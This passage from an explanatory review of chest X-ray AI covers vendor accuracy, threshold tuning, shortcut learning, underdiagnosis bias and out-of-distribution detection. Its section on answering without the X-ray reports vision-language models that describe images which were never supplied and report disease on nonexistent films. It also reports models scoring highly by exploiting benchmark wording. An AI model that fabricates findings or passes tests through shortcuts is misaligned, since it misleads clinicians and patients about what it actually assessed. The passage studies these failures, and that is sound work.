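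| Finding | Sensitivity, product A | Sensitivity, product B | Specificity, product A | Specificity, product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 76.9% | 46.3% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Fluid around the lung | 91.3% | 60.5% | 87.1% | 95.5% |
| Airspace disease | 79.6% | 74.9% | 89.3% | 93.7% |

Product A caught more cases and raised more false alarms in every row. The makers may have set different thresholds for models of similar quality, but nobody can check this without the underlying scores. For pneumothorax, the pattern reversed. Product B found 17 of 20 cases but raised roughly 400 false alarms, so only 4% of its flags were correct. Product A found 12 cases and raised about 20 false alarms, so 38% of its flags were correct. Twenty cases are too few to say which product is more sensitive, but the difference in false alarms is clear.

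Product B has FDA clearance, and its maker says it was trained on about 4 million films, compared with 300,000 for product A. The hospital could not have predicted from either fact that product B would miss two in five cases of fluid around the lung. Product B missed more than half of these cases on bedside films, while product A did almost as well on bedside films as on standard ones. Product B would therefore be much less useful in an intensive care unit, where most films are taken at the bedside, than its average performance suggests.

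*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for hChestXR, a Turkish product tested on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using a similar CT check. The product detected 90% of pneumothoraces and 91% of fractures, with a specificity of 98% for both. It did worst on atelectasis, with a sensitivity of 64%. The study included only 21 pneumothoraces and 32 fractures, and it excluded abnormalities that radiologists couldn't see on the film. Even so, the results for these two conditions are far better than the averages for research models, so the study by Xu and colleagues is probably too pessimistic a guide to what hospitals can buy.

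Doctors also miss findings on chest X-rays. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* compared another product with a radiology resident on 784 emergency patients, taking a senior radiologist's reading as correct. The product caught 76% of lung opacities and 60% of cases of fluid around the lung, while the resident caught 71% and 67%. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, experienced radiologists caught 88% of cases of fluid around the lung in their written reports and the software caught 74%, though the radiologists had side views that the software doesn't use.

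### Whether local thresholds close the gap

If the problem is a misplaced threshold, a hospital could move it. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues tried this at a university hospital in Munich (*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, 2025). Some of them work for Siemens Healthineers, which makes this kind of software.

They first used 563 films that six radiologists had read, many of them showing disease, to measure the software's sensitivity at each threshold. They then ran it on all 15,786 upright chest films the hospital took in 2018 to see how many it would flag. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the share of films flagged. They lowered it until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have meant flagging more than one additional percentage point of films, and did this separately for inpatients and outpatients. A radiologist who had not read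 the first set checked the results on 200 films from each group.

The maker's threshold for fluid around the lung was much too high for outpatients. Of the 200 films in that group, 47 showed fluid. The software caught 22 of these at the maker's threshold, with three false alarms. At the new threshold it caught 41, with 47 false alarms. Over the whole year, the new threshold would have raised the share of outpatient films flagged for fluid from 11% to 44%. Whether finding 19 more cases is worth 44 more false alarms depends on what happens to patients whose fluid is missed and on how busy the radiologists are.

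Retuning did not always involve this trade-off. For nodules in inpatients, a higher threshold cut false alarms from 60 to 34, and the software still caught 10 of 11 cases. For pneumothorax in outpatients, a lower threshold raised false alarms from 7 to 50 and caught no additional cases, though there were only 5 to find.

How much a hospital can gain depends on how well the model ranks its films. If the scores of diseased and disease-free films both follow bell curves of equal width, specificity at 95% sensitivity follows directly from the AUROC:

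$$Sp = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}) - 1.645\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point.

| AUROC | Specificity at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but the table shows when retuning is worthwhile. The Thai system ranks atelectasis so well that a lower threshold should catch most of the missed cases with few extra false positives. The DenseNet at Stanford had an AUROC of 0.83 for oedema, so a threshold that caught 95% of cases would also flag about 62% of the films without it. Chapagai and colleagues are right to recommend local tuning, since detecting one case in 121 is useless, but tuning wouldn't make their network a good oedema detector. Xu and colleagues found a specificity of 0.37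 even with ideal tuning, so only a better model would improve it.

Separate thresholds help most when a hospital's machines or patient groups produce different scores. Suppose the two sets of films in the first table came from two machines in one hospital. A single threshold of 0.2 would catch all eight films with oedema and falsely flag five of the eight without it. Using 0.5 for the first machine and 0.2 for the second would also catch all eight but falsely flag only two. There is evidence from mammography that this works for real machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the best threshold was 16 for one maker's machines, 30 for another's and 37 for a third's. Using these instead of a single threshold cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and detected about the same number of cancers.

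To do any of this, a hospital needs the model's scores and permission to change the threshold. Basar and colleagues received only yes-or-no answers from hChestXR, so they couldn't calculate an AUROC. In Ankara, Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues couldn't retune both products because they didn't have scores and adjustable thresholds for both. Rafferty and Rajan kept their thresholds fixed when they tested models on outside data because they think hospitals can rarely change them. With a product like hChestXR, a hospital can measure how much disease the software misses, but it has to ask the maker to adjust the software.

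## Whether correct answers come from signs of disease

Chest X-ray models often get part of their score from cues other than signs of disease. Researchers have found models that respond to the hospital a film came from, the way the patient was positioned or a drain a doctor had already inserted. Software that never receives the X-ray can score highly on some benchmarks for vision-language models. Most of the models studied seem to respond to real signs of disease as well, but it is hard to tell how much of their scores comes from those signs.

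### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Training rewards such a cue because the loss depends only on the output and the label. If staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, the look of a portable film predicts pneumonia. Other possible shortcuts are the contrast of a particular scanner and the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the film to show left and right.

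Suppose a developer pools 1,000 films from each of two hospitals. In hospital A's set, 300 films are from patients with pneumonia, compared with 20 in hospital B's. A model that gives every film the overall rate, 0.16, has an average loss of 0.44. A model that has learned only to recognise the hospital, and nothing about lungs, would score every film from A at 0.30 and every film from B at 0.02. Its average loss is 0.35, so training will favour it over the first model.

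This model also gets a respectable AUROC. Pair a random film that shows pneumonia with a random film that doesn't:

| Film with pneumonia | Film without | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 54.7% | 1 |
| Same hospital as the other film | Same hospital as the other film | 42.7% | ½ (tied scores) |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 2.6% | 0 |

The credits add up to an AUROC of 0.76. Within either hospital every film has the same score, so the AUROC there is 0.5. For any model that responds to a single yes-or-no cue,

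$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of diseased films with the cue and $b$ is the share of disease-free films with it. Here $a$ is 300/320 and $b$ is 700/1,680.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The classic demonstration comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 films from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. The researchers trained networks on the CheXNet recipe, using films from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept Indiana for external validation. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

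| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both scored 0.931 on the pooled films, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Most of that difference must come from the network telling the hospitals apart. Given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, the formula above gives 0.86 for a model that uses only the hospital where each film was taken. The researchers tested such a model, and it scored 0.861.

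Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. The metal markers helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because much of the rest of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

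The team tested whether a pneumonia model relies on recognising the hospital, since being able to recognise it doesn't prove that the model does so. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled films and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled films and 0.641 in Indiana. The higher score on pooled films therefore didn't mean the model was better. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop there is less certain.

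Training on films from only one hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the departments used machines from different makers, and that the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed.

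Part of the gap in pneumonia rates between hospitals came from the labels, because the Mount Sinai labelling program counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospital's true rate is therefore uncertain, but the demonstration still holds, since a model can exploit a difference in labelling as easily as a difference in disease.

### Shortcuts that survive a second hospital

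During the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors by taking positive films from one source and negative films from another. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way. Their 408 positive films came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their 112,120 negative films came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as an arrow drawn on a published figure, separated the two groups perfectly.

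The networks did well on unused films from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did badly on films from elsewhere, even though the Spanish positive and negative films came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. Performance still dropped when a Spanish film counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs didn't cause the drop.

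The researchers tested particular cues by swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources of films were positioned differently.

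Positioning is the shortcut that carried over to the outside data from Spain, so it could explain some of the performance that remained there. The researchers infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, but they didn't measure how much of the half that remained depended on positioning.

A model could pass external validation without using any information from the lungs if it learned to recognise portable films. Suppose that 500 of a hospital's 1,000 films are portable, and that pneumonia appears on 100 of these and on 20 of the standard films. A model that only detects whether a film is portable has an AUROC of 0.69. If a second hospital uses portable machines for the same kinds of patients, the AUROC there is also 0.69, and the model appears to generalise. In an intensive care unit where every film is portable, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better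 than chance.

A failure at a second hospital doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, either. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024), Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues trained a COVID-19 network on 300 films from one Fujifilm machine model at one Spanish hospital. Half of the films were positive, so the network couldn't infer the label from the machine. Its AUROC still fell by 0.10 at another hospital with the same model of machine, and by 0.19 there on a machine from a different maker. On a third machine, which converts X-ray exposure to brightness differently, it fell to chance. The network had probably learned signs of disease in a form specific to the Fujifilm images. Each test used only 94 films, but the drop to chance is too large to be explained by the small sample.

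### Drains and other hidden subgroups

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the pneumothorax detector that scored 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without. Hidden stratification means that one label covers several kinds of case and the model does much worse on one of them than its average suggests. The detector was a public copy of CheXNet. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, so he checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain.

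As in Oakden-Rayner's check of the dataset's labels, 80% of these pneumothorax cases had a drain. The positive predictive value was 0.90 for cases with a drain, which are usually harmless, and 0.60 for cases without one, which can kill if left untreated.

The 80% is higher than the 59% calculated earlier from the detector's three AUROCs. That calculation assumed that all three were measured with the same disease-free films, which now looks wrong. If only 20% of a hospital's pneumothorax cases have no drain, the local test of that subgroup would need about 35,000 films, twice the earlier estimate.

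*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a design that can show whether a model does worse on pneumothoraces without drains because it relies on drains or because those cases are harder to see. Drains appear in 75% of the training films with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without, but the test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. A model that recognised only drains would score 0.75 on films with the same mix as the training set and 0.5 on the test set.

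Newer models have the same problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sourget and colleagues in which six vision-language models all did better on films with drains. Pedersen's team then trained a pneumothorax classifier on the image features of one of these models, MedCLIP. The classifier's AUROC was 0.840 among films with drains and 0.812 among films without.

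This small gap is less reassuring than it looks. Each figure comes from comparing films that all have a drain or all lack one, so a classifier that responded only to drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. The drain labels are also poor. For films without a pneumothorax, they came from another network, which reported a drain on 46% of them, surely too many. It also missed some drains. The researchers looked at five films and found an unlabelled drain on three.

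A model can also use one disease as a shortcut to another, because some findings, such as an enlarged heart and oedema, tend to occur together. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that edits real X-rays to change the findings on them. Its results suggest that classifiers trained on many findings may respond to a related finding instead of the intended one. A model that relied on an enlarged heart to detect oedema would miss oedema in a patient whose heart is normal.

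Hospitals can't find most of these subgroups by sorting results by age or sex. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records developers can most easily get don't always match the subgroups where models fail. Some weaknesses depend on image properties that nobody records, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

### Which patients the models miss

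In CheXbreak, Chen and colleagues also tested whether other findings on a film predicted a model's mistakes. Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, significantly predicted errors on fluid around the lung in four of the ten models, on enlarged heart in three and on consolidation in two. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 50 tests, and the study found nine. But all ten models were run on the same 700 studies, so the tests weren't independent. The researchers had only the models' outputs, so they couldn't tell why devices mattered. Possible reasons are that patients with several tubes are usually sicker and that their films are harder to read.

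Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published the best-known study of which patients these networks miss, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of the three with 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease label whom the network classified as having no finding. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

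The networks missed more of the ill patients in these groups but raised fewer false alarms among the healthy ones, which suggests that they gave these groups lower disease scores. For young patients, a likely reason is that few of them are ill. A network that can estimate age from the film will lower a young patient's score, so more of the young patients who are ill fall below the threshold. A report of no finding was still more often right for younger patients than for older ones, because fewer of the younger ones were ill.

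The pattern was different in ChestX-ray14, where the most underdiagnosed groups were men and people over 80, though the figure for people over 80 came from very few films. The study's labels also came from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook disease in some groups, the study would count those patients as healthy and underestimate how many the networks miss. These results don't show which features of the film caused the differences.

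The differences persist in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rate on MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Answering without the X-ray

A vision-language model that answers questions can also use the question itself as a shortcut. If a benchmark asks about a rib fracture mostly when there is one, the model can answer "yes" and usually be correct without using the film. Researchers can test for this by withholding the film.

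In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

The team also gave four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Guessing accounts for part of this. On yes-or-no questions, a model that was right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But guessing can't explain the ReXVQA result.

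The models seldom mentioned that the image was missing and usually described one anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose chest X-rays and other medical images that didn't exist, it reported disease more often than not. If an X-ray failed to upload in a hospital, a model could therefore still return a confident diagnosis. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A developer who tells the model that the image is missing will therefore underestimate how much of its score comes from the text.

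Withholding the X-ray shows whether a benchmark's questions can be answered without it, but not how a model uses the X-ray when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's X-ray. They asked five vision-language models and two text-only models 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A classifier that uses only the image answered the subset of questions about whether a finding was present.

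LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the new film had the same finding as when it didn't. The other three vision-language models and the classifier did use the image. They changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label, and 18–26% when it had the same label. These rates should have been 100% and 0%.

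Even these results don't prove that the models were looking at disease, because the swapped films could also differ in tubes, positioning or other findings. To narrow the possible explanations, the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The four systems changed between 6% and 34% of their correct answers, but two radiologists who took the same test changed only 38% and 13% of theirs. Some findings are visible outside the marked area, so an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model used a shortcut.

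The study also shows how a benchmark can lead to a false claim that a model matches doctors. On 80 films that all showed the finding in question, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes. On 200 films, half of which showed the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 50%, the best system scored 73%, and two radiologists scored 82% and 86%.

A benchmark score for a vision-language model therefore means little without a text-only model's score on the same questions. On the questions that required the film, the best vision-language model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 63%, and the better text-only model had 53%. The gap of about ten points is a fairer measure of what the image contributed than the 63%. A model without X-rays also outscored radiologists on ReXVQA, so a lead over radiologists there doesn't by itself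 show that a model can read X-rays. Classifiers that take only a film and score each finding don't have this particular problem, because they get no question to exploit.

### When a cue is a fault

Defenders of these models can reply that doctors also use context. A radiologist who knows that a patient was too ill to stand will rightly take a faint shadow in the lung more seriously. In the earlier example, pneumonia appears on 20% of portable films and 4% of standard ones. If a faint shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by six, a patient with that shadow has a 60% chance of pneumonia on a portable film and a 20% chance on a standard one. A model that ignored the type of film would be less accurate at that hospital.

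If the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone, pneumonia will appear on 12% of portable films. The same shadow will then mean a 45% chance of pneumonia, but the model will still output 60%, so a cue that used to improve its accuracy will reduce it.

Relying on a cue is therefore a fault when the cue's link to the disease will not hold for the hospital, patients and purpose the model is used for. Chest drains are used to treat pneumothorax in nearly every hospital, so a detector that relies on them could pass external validation worldwide. But drains are useless for detecting pneumothorax in untreated patients, whom the software is supposed to find. They would be a good clue if a radiologist only wanted to count past cases in an archive.

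| Cue | Why it predicts disease | Where the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the left-right marker | One source of training films has more disease | At almost any other hospital |
| Portable film | Staff use portable machines for sicker patients | On a ward where every film is portable |
| Chest drain | Doctors use it to treat pneumothorax | Among untreated patients |
| Enlarged heart, as a cue for oedema | The two often occur together | In patients who have only one of them |
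| Wording of the question | The benchmark's authors followed a pattern | When a doctor asks the question |

Age is harder to classify. Disease is rarer in young people, and this will be true at other hospitals too, so by this rule a model may use age. But the model will still miss a larger share of the young patients who are ill. A hospital could lower the threshold for flagging disease in young patients and accept more false alarms, but whether it should is a question of fairness that can't be settled by how well age predicts disease.

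## Whether models recognise abnormalities they were not trained on

Models recognise some unfamiliar abnormalities, mainly those that look like diseases in their training data. One system trained only to separate normal from abnormal films detected tuberculosis well, although its developers had removed the known tuberculosis cases from its training data. A model with a fixed list of findings is more likely to classify an unlisted disease as normal, especially if nothing else is wrong with the patient's chest. Software can learn to reject an X-ray of a knee almost every time, but no method tested so far identifies chest films with a subtle, unfamiliar disease without also rejecting many ordinary ones.

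### Two opposite errors

An unfamiliar image can produce a confident false finding or a confident all-clear. False findings tend to come from images that aren't chest X-rays. If a patient has both chest and knee X-rayed and someone mislabels the images, the chest software may receive the knee image and report pneumonia. A false all-clear comes from an ordinary chest X-ray that shows a disease the model has no label for. One example is pneumomediastinum, a leak of air into the middle of the chest, which the software in Mississauga missed. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *CheXseen* that the most widely used training datasets have no label for it.

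Both errors arise because a classifier can only score the labels it was trained on. Its score for a label depends on where the image lies relative to a boundary between X-rays with and without that finding. The score doesn't measure whether the training data included anything similar to the image.

Suppose a pneumonia model responds to a single feature $z$, the amount of pale, hazy texture in the image, and calculates its raw score as $s = 2z - 3$.

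| Image | $z$ | Raw score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical healthy chest | 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Typical pneumonia | 2.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Knee | 5 | 7 | 0.999 |
| Pneumomediastinum | 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 |

The knee X-ray gets the highest output because it contains more pale texture than any lung. The film with pneumomediastinum scores the same as a healthy chest because thin dark lines of air beside the heart don't affect the pale-texture feature. Real networks have many more features, but training rewards a feature only for helping to predict the labels.

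Some classifiers have to choose one label from several. They use a softmax function, which turns the raw scores into shares of 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax converts raw scores of 1, 6 and 2 into a probability of about 98% for the top label. Doubling the scores to 2, 12 and 4 raises that to more than 99.9%, so an odd image that triggers stronger responses can make the model look more certain. Softmax also ignores the overall level of the scores, so −9, −4 and −8, which are each 10 lower than the original scores, give the same 98%.

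Most chest X-ray models use a separate sigmoid for each finding, so every output can be low at once. That seems safer, since the model can reject all its labels. On a film with pneumomediastinum, its outputs might look like this:

| Finding | Raw score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Consolidation | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Fluid around the lung | −4.0 | 0.02 |

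All of these answers are correct, and the model is at least 92% confident in each. But software that detects none of the findings on its list reports the film as normal.

Training can reinforce the mistake of treating an unlisted abnormality as normal. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose training films had labels for 30 categories. A film that showed only abnormalities outside the list was labelled zero for every category. The organisers warn that such a film is not confirmed as normal, but the training loss is still lower when a model gives it low outputs for every category. ChestX-ray14 has a similar problem, because its "no finding" label means only that none of the 14 listed findings is present. A model trained on that label can learn to call an unlisted disease "no finding".

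### Knees and hands

In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) trained a version of the chest X-ray model CheXNet with an extra output for "no finding", then gave it 11,580 X-rays of other body parts, including arms and children's hands. The model classified all of them as showing lung disease. The researchers also report an AUROC of 0.5 for separating these images from chest X-rays, but that figure adds little, because a model with no way to reject images accepts them all.

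A radiologist would see at once that the film shows a knee, so the false finding is unlikely to lead to the wrong treatment. It could still do harm if the software sorts the worklist, because the knee film would move ahead of films from patients who need urgent attention. Wollek and colleagues also expect doctors to stop trusting software that repeatedly makes such mistakes.

### Diseases left out of training

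Shi and colleagues studied the false all-clear by hiding diseases from a model. They divided CheXpert's labels into three "seen" diseases (consolidation, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung) and six "unseen" ones, which included pneumothorax, oedema and fractures. They then trained networks with different amounts of information about the unseen diseases, and tested how well each network's "no disease" output separated healthy from diseased films in a set of 500 studies. These are the AUROCs:

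| Training films | Only seen diseases | Only unseen diseases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films, with all labels | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| All films, without labels for the unseen diseases | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| No films showing the unseen diseases | 0.968 | 0.937 | 0.997 |

The researchers conclude that models tend to mistake unseen diseases for "no disease", but their figures support a milder claim. Even the network in the last row ranked a film with only unseen diseases above a healthy one about 94% of the time. The drop in AUROC from 0.957 to 0.937 still matters. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a network that caught 95% of these films would correctly clear about 78% of healthy films at 0.957 and 70% at 0.937. A hospital would most want to know how many unseen diseases the network would miss at a fixed threshold, which the study doesn't report.

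In the middle row, removing the labels for the unseen diseases did no measurable harm as long as films showing those diseases stayed in the training set. This is probably because each film kept its original value for the "no disease" label, so a film showing only a fracture still counted as diseased. If the label for normal films is accurate, developers may not need a separate label for every disease.

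Shi and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the values from each network's second-to-last layer to predict whether a film showed any unseen disease. For the network that had never been shown these diseases, the AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.851 when the second classifier used the network's final outputs. The researchers suggest that the last layer discards information that doesn't help with the training labels. But the second classifier learned from 200 studies in which radiologists had labelled the six diseases, and it was tested on the same six. A developer could therefore use this method to add a known disease with little labelled data, but not to detect one that nobody has labelled.

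Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, avoided a list of diseases altogether. The team, mostly from Google, trained a network on about 250,000 films from five Indian cities, labelled only as normal or abnormal. They removed every case with a known diagnosis or any mention of tuberculosis in the report, and the films dated from before COVID-19. They then tested the network on both diseases and compared it with radiologists who judged the same films as normal or abnormal. These are the results at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms:

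| Test films | AUROC | Network's sensitivity | Network's specificity | Radiologists' sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen | 0.95 | 81% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Tuberculosis, Maryland | 0.97 | 91% | 94% | 79% | 96% |
| COVID-19, first Illinois hospital | 0.68 | 23% | 90% | 55% | 75% |
| COVID-19, second Illinois hospital | 0.65 | 17% | 94% | 53% | 68% |

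For tuberculosis, the network caught more cases than the radiologists, with a similar rate of false alarms. Its poor COVID-19 figures are partly due to the scoring, which counted only COVID-19 as positive, so a correct warning about another disease counted as a false alarm. At the two hospitals, 25% and 31% of the patients without COVID-19 had some other abnormality on their film. Many patients with COVID-19 also have a normal film, which would explain why the radiologists missed almost half of the COVID-19 cases. When the researchers instead tested whether the network could tell abnormal films from normal ones, its AUROC was 0.86 at both hospitals.

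The study's network flagged 20 of 21 COVID-19 patients whose first laboratory test had wrongly come back negative. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the network could only have done so at its more sensitive threshold, where it flagged at least 90% of all the films from these hospitals.

The tuberculosis result has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the thresholds using 200 films from the Shenzhen collection, so tuberculosis wasn't completely new to the network when they measured its sensitivity, though this doesn't affect the AUROCs. More importantly, tuberculosis causes pale patches, fluid and other signs that also appear in diseases the network had seen. Nabulsi and colleagues say that they tested unseen diseases rather than unseen image features. There is some evidence on unusual features. The network did better than radiologists on a group that combined films whose abnormality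 wasn't on the predefined list, such as a mass near the root of the lung, with films whose abnormality the radiologists couldn't agree on.

A general detector also has drawbacks. On ordinary films from the Indian hospitals, the software at its more sensitive threshold flagged 98% of abnormal films and cleared 30% of all films, but two-thirds of the films it flagged were normal. It also doesn't identify the abnormality in a flagged film, so a radiologist has to work that out unaided. The study was retrospective, but *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a later prospective silent trial of similar software at several hospitals.

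### Ways to recognise an unfamiliar image

Developers can add a score that estimates how familiar an image is and reject images that fall on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest is the **maximum probability**, the model's highest output:

$$C(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A low value suggests an unfamiliar image, but softmax can give almost any image a high value, as the example above showed. A model with only sigmoid outputs for diseases also gives every healthy film a low value.

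The **energy score** keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax throws away:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{s_k(x)}$$

A higher energy suggests a less familiar image. For example, raw scores of 1, 6 and 2 have an energy of −6.0, while −9, −4 and −8 have an energy of +4.0. When each label has its own sigmoid, its energy is $-\log(1+e^{s_k})$, where $s_k$ is the label's raw score. Wollek and colleagues based one familiarity score on the strongest label-wise energy and another on the highest raw score. Each label's energy depends only on its raw score, so the two familiarity scores should rank images in almost the same order. Their average AUROCs for detecting images of other body parts were 0.724 and 0.726.

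**Distance in feature space** uses the values inside the network. The developer calculates the average feature values $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ of training films and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features $z$ from the nearest class, in its squared form, is

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

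In the one-feature example, suppose healthy films average 0.5 and pneumonia films 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The knee film, at 5, is five standard deviations from the nearer average, so $D$ is 25 and the software would reject it. The film with pneumomediastinum is exactly at the healthy average, so its $D$ is 0, because distance can only reveal differences that change the network's features.

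An **ensemble** averages the outputs of $M$ separately trained models:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

If the models disagree, the average moves away from 0 and 1, and the disagreement can serve as a warning. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* (2025) describes five models that check a commercial product without access to its inner workings. In tests on CT scans, the method flagged cases in which the product's answer was doubtful. But five models trained with the same labels can all miss the same abnormality. If none has a label for pneumomediastinum, they may well all classify a film that shows it as normal.

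**ODIN**, a method from general computer vision, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the model more confident:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x)\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. The method then measures the confidence again, on the assumption that the change raises it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

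Wollek and colleagues propose **in-distribution voting**, which shows the model foreign images during training and teaches it to give them a low output for every label, including "no finding". The software then accepts an image only if

$$p_k(x) \ge t_k \quad \text{for at least one label } k$$

where $t_k$ is a threshold set for that label. A healthy chest passes because its "no finding" output is high.

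### Gross and subtle cases

These methods detect gross differences far better than subtle ones. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) first repeated a standard computer vision test, in which a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles has to recognise pictures of house numbers as foreign. They then ran similar tests with chest X-rays. One network, trained to distinguish an enlarged heart from pneumothorax, had to recognise fractures as foreign. Another, trained to distinguish lung opacity from fluid around the lung, had to do the same for fractures and pneumonia. The table compares the AUROCs from these tests with the averages that Wollek and colleagues found for other body parts.

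| Method | House numbers | Other body parts | Fractures | Fractures and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.939 | not tested | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Highest raw score | not tested | 0.726 | not tested | not tested |
| Distance in feature space | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Ensemble | 0.960 | not tested | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | not tested | 0.841 | 0.862 |
| In-distribution voting | not tested | 0.999 | not tested | not tested |

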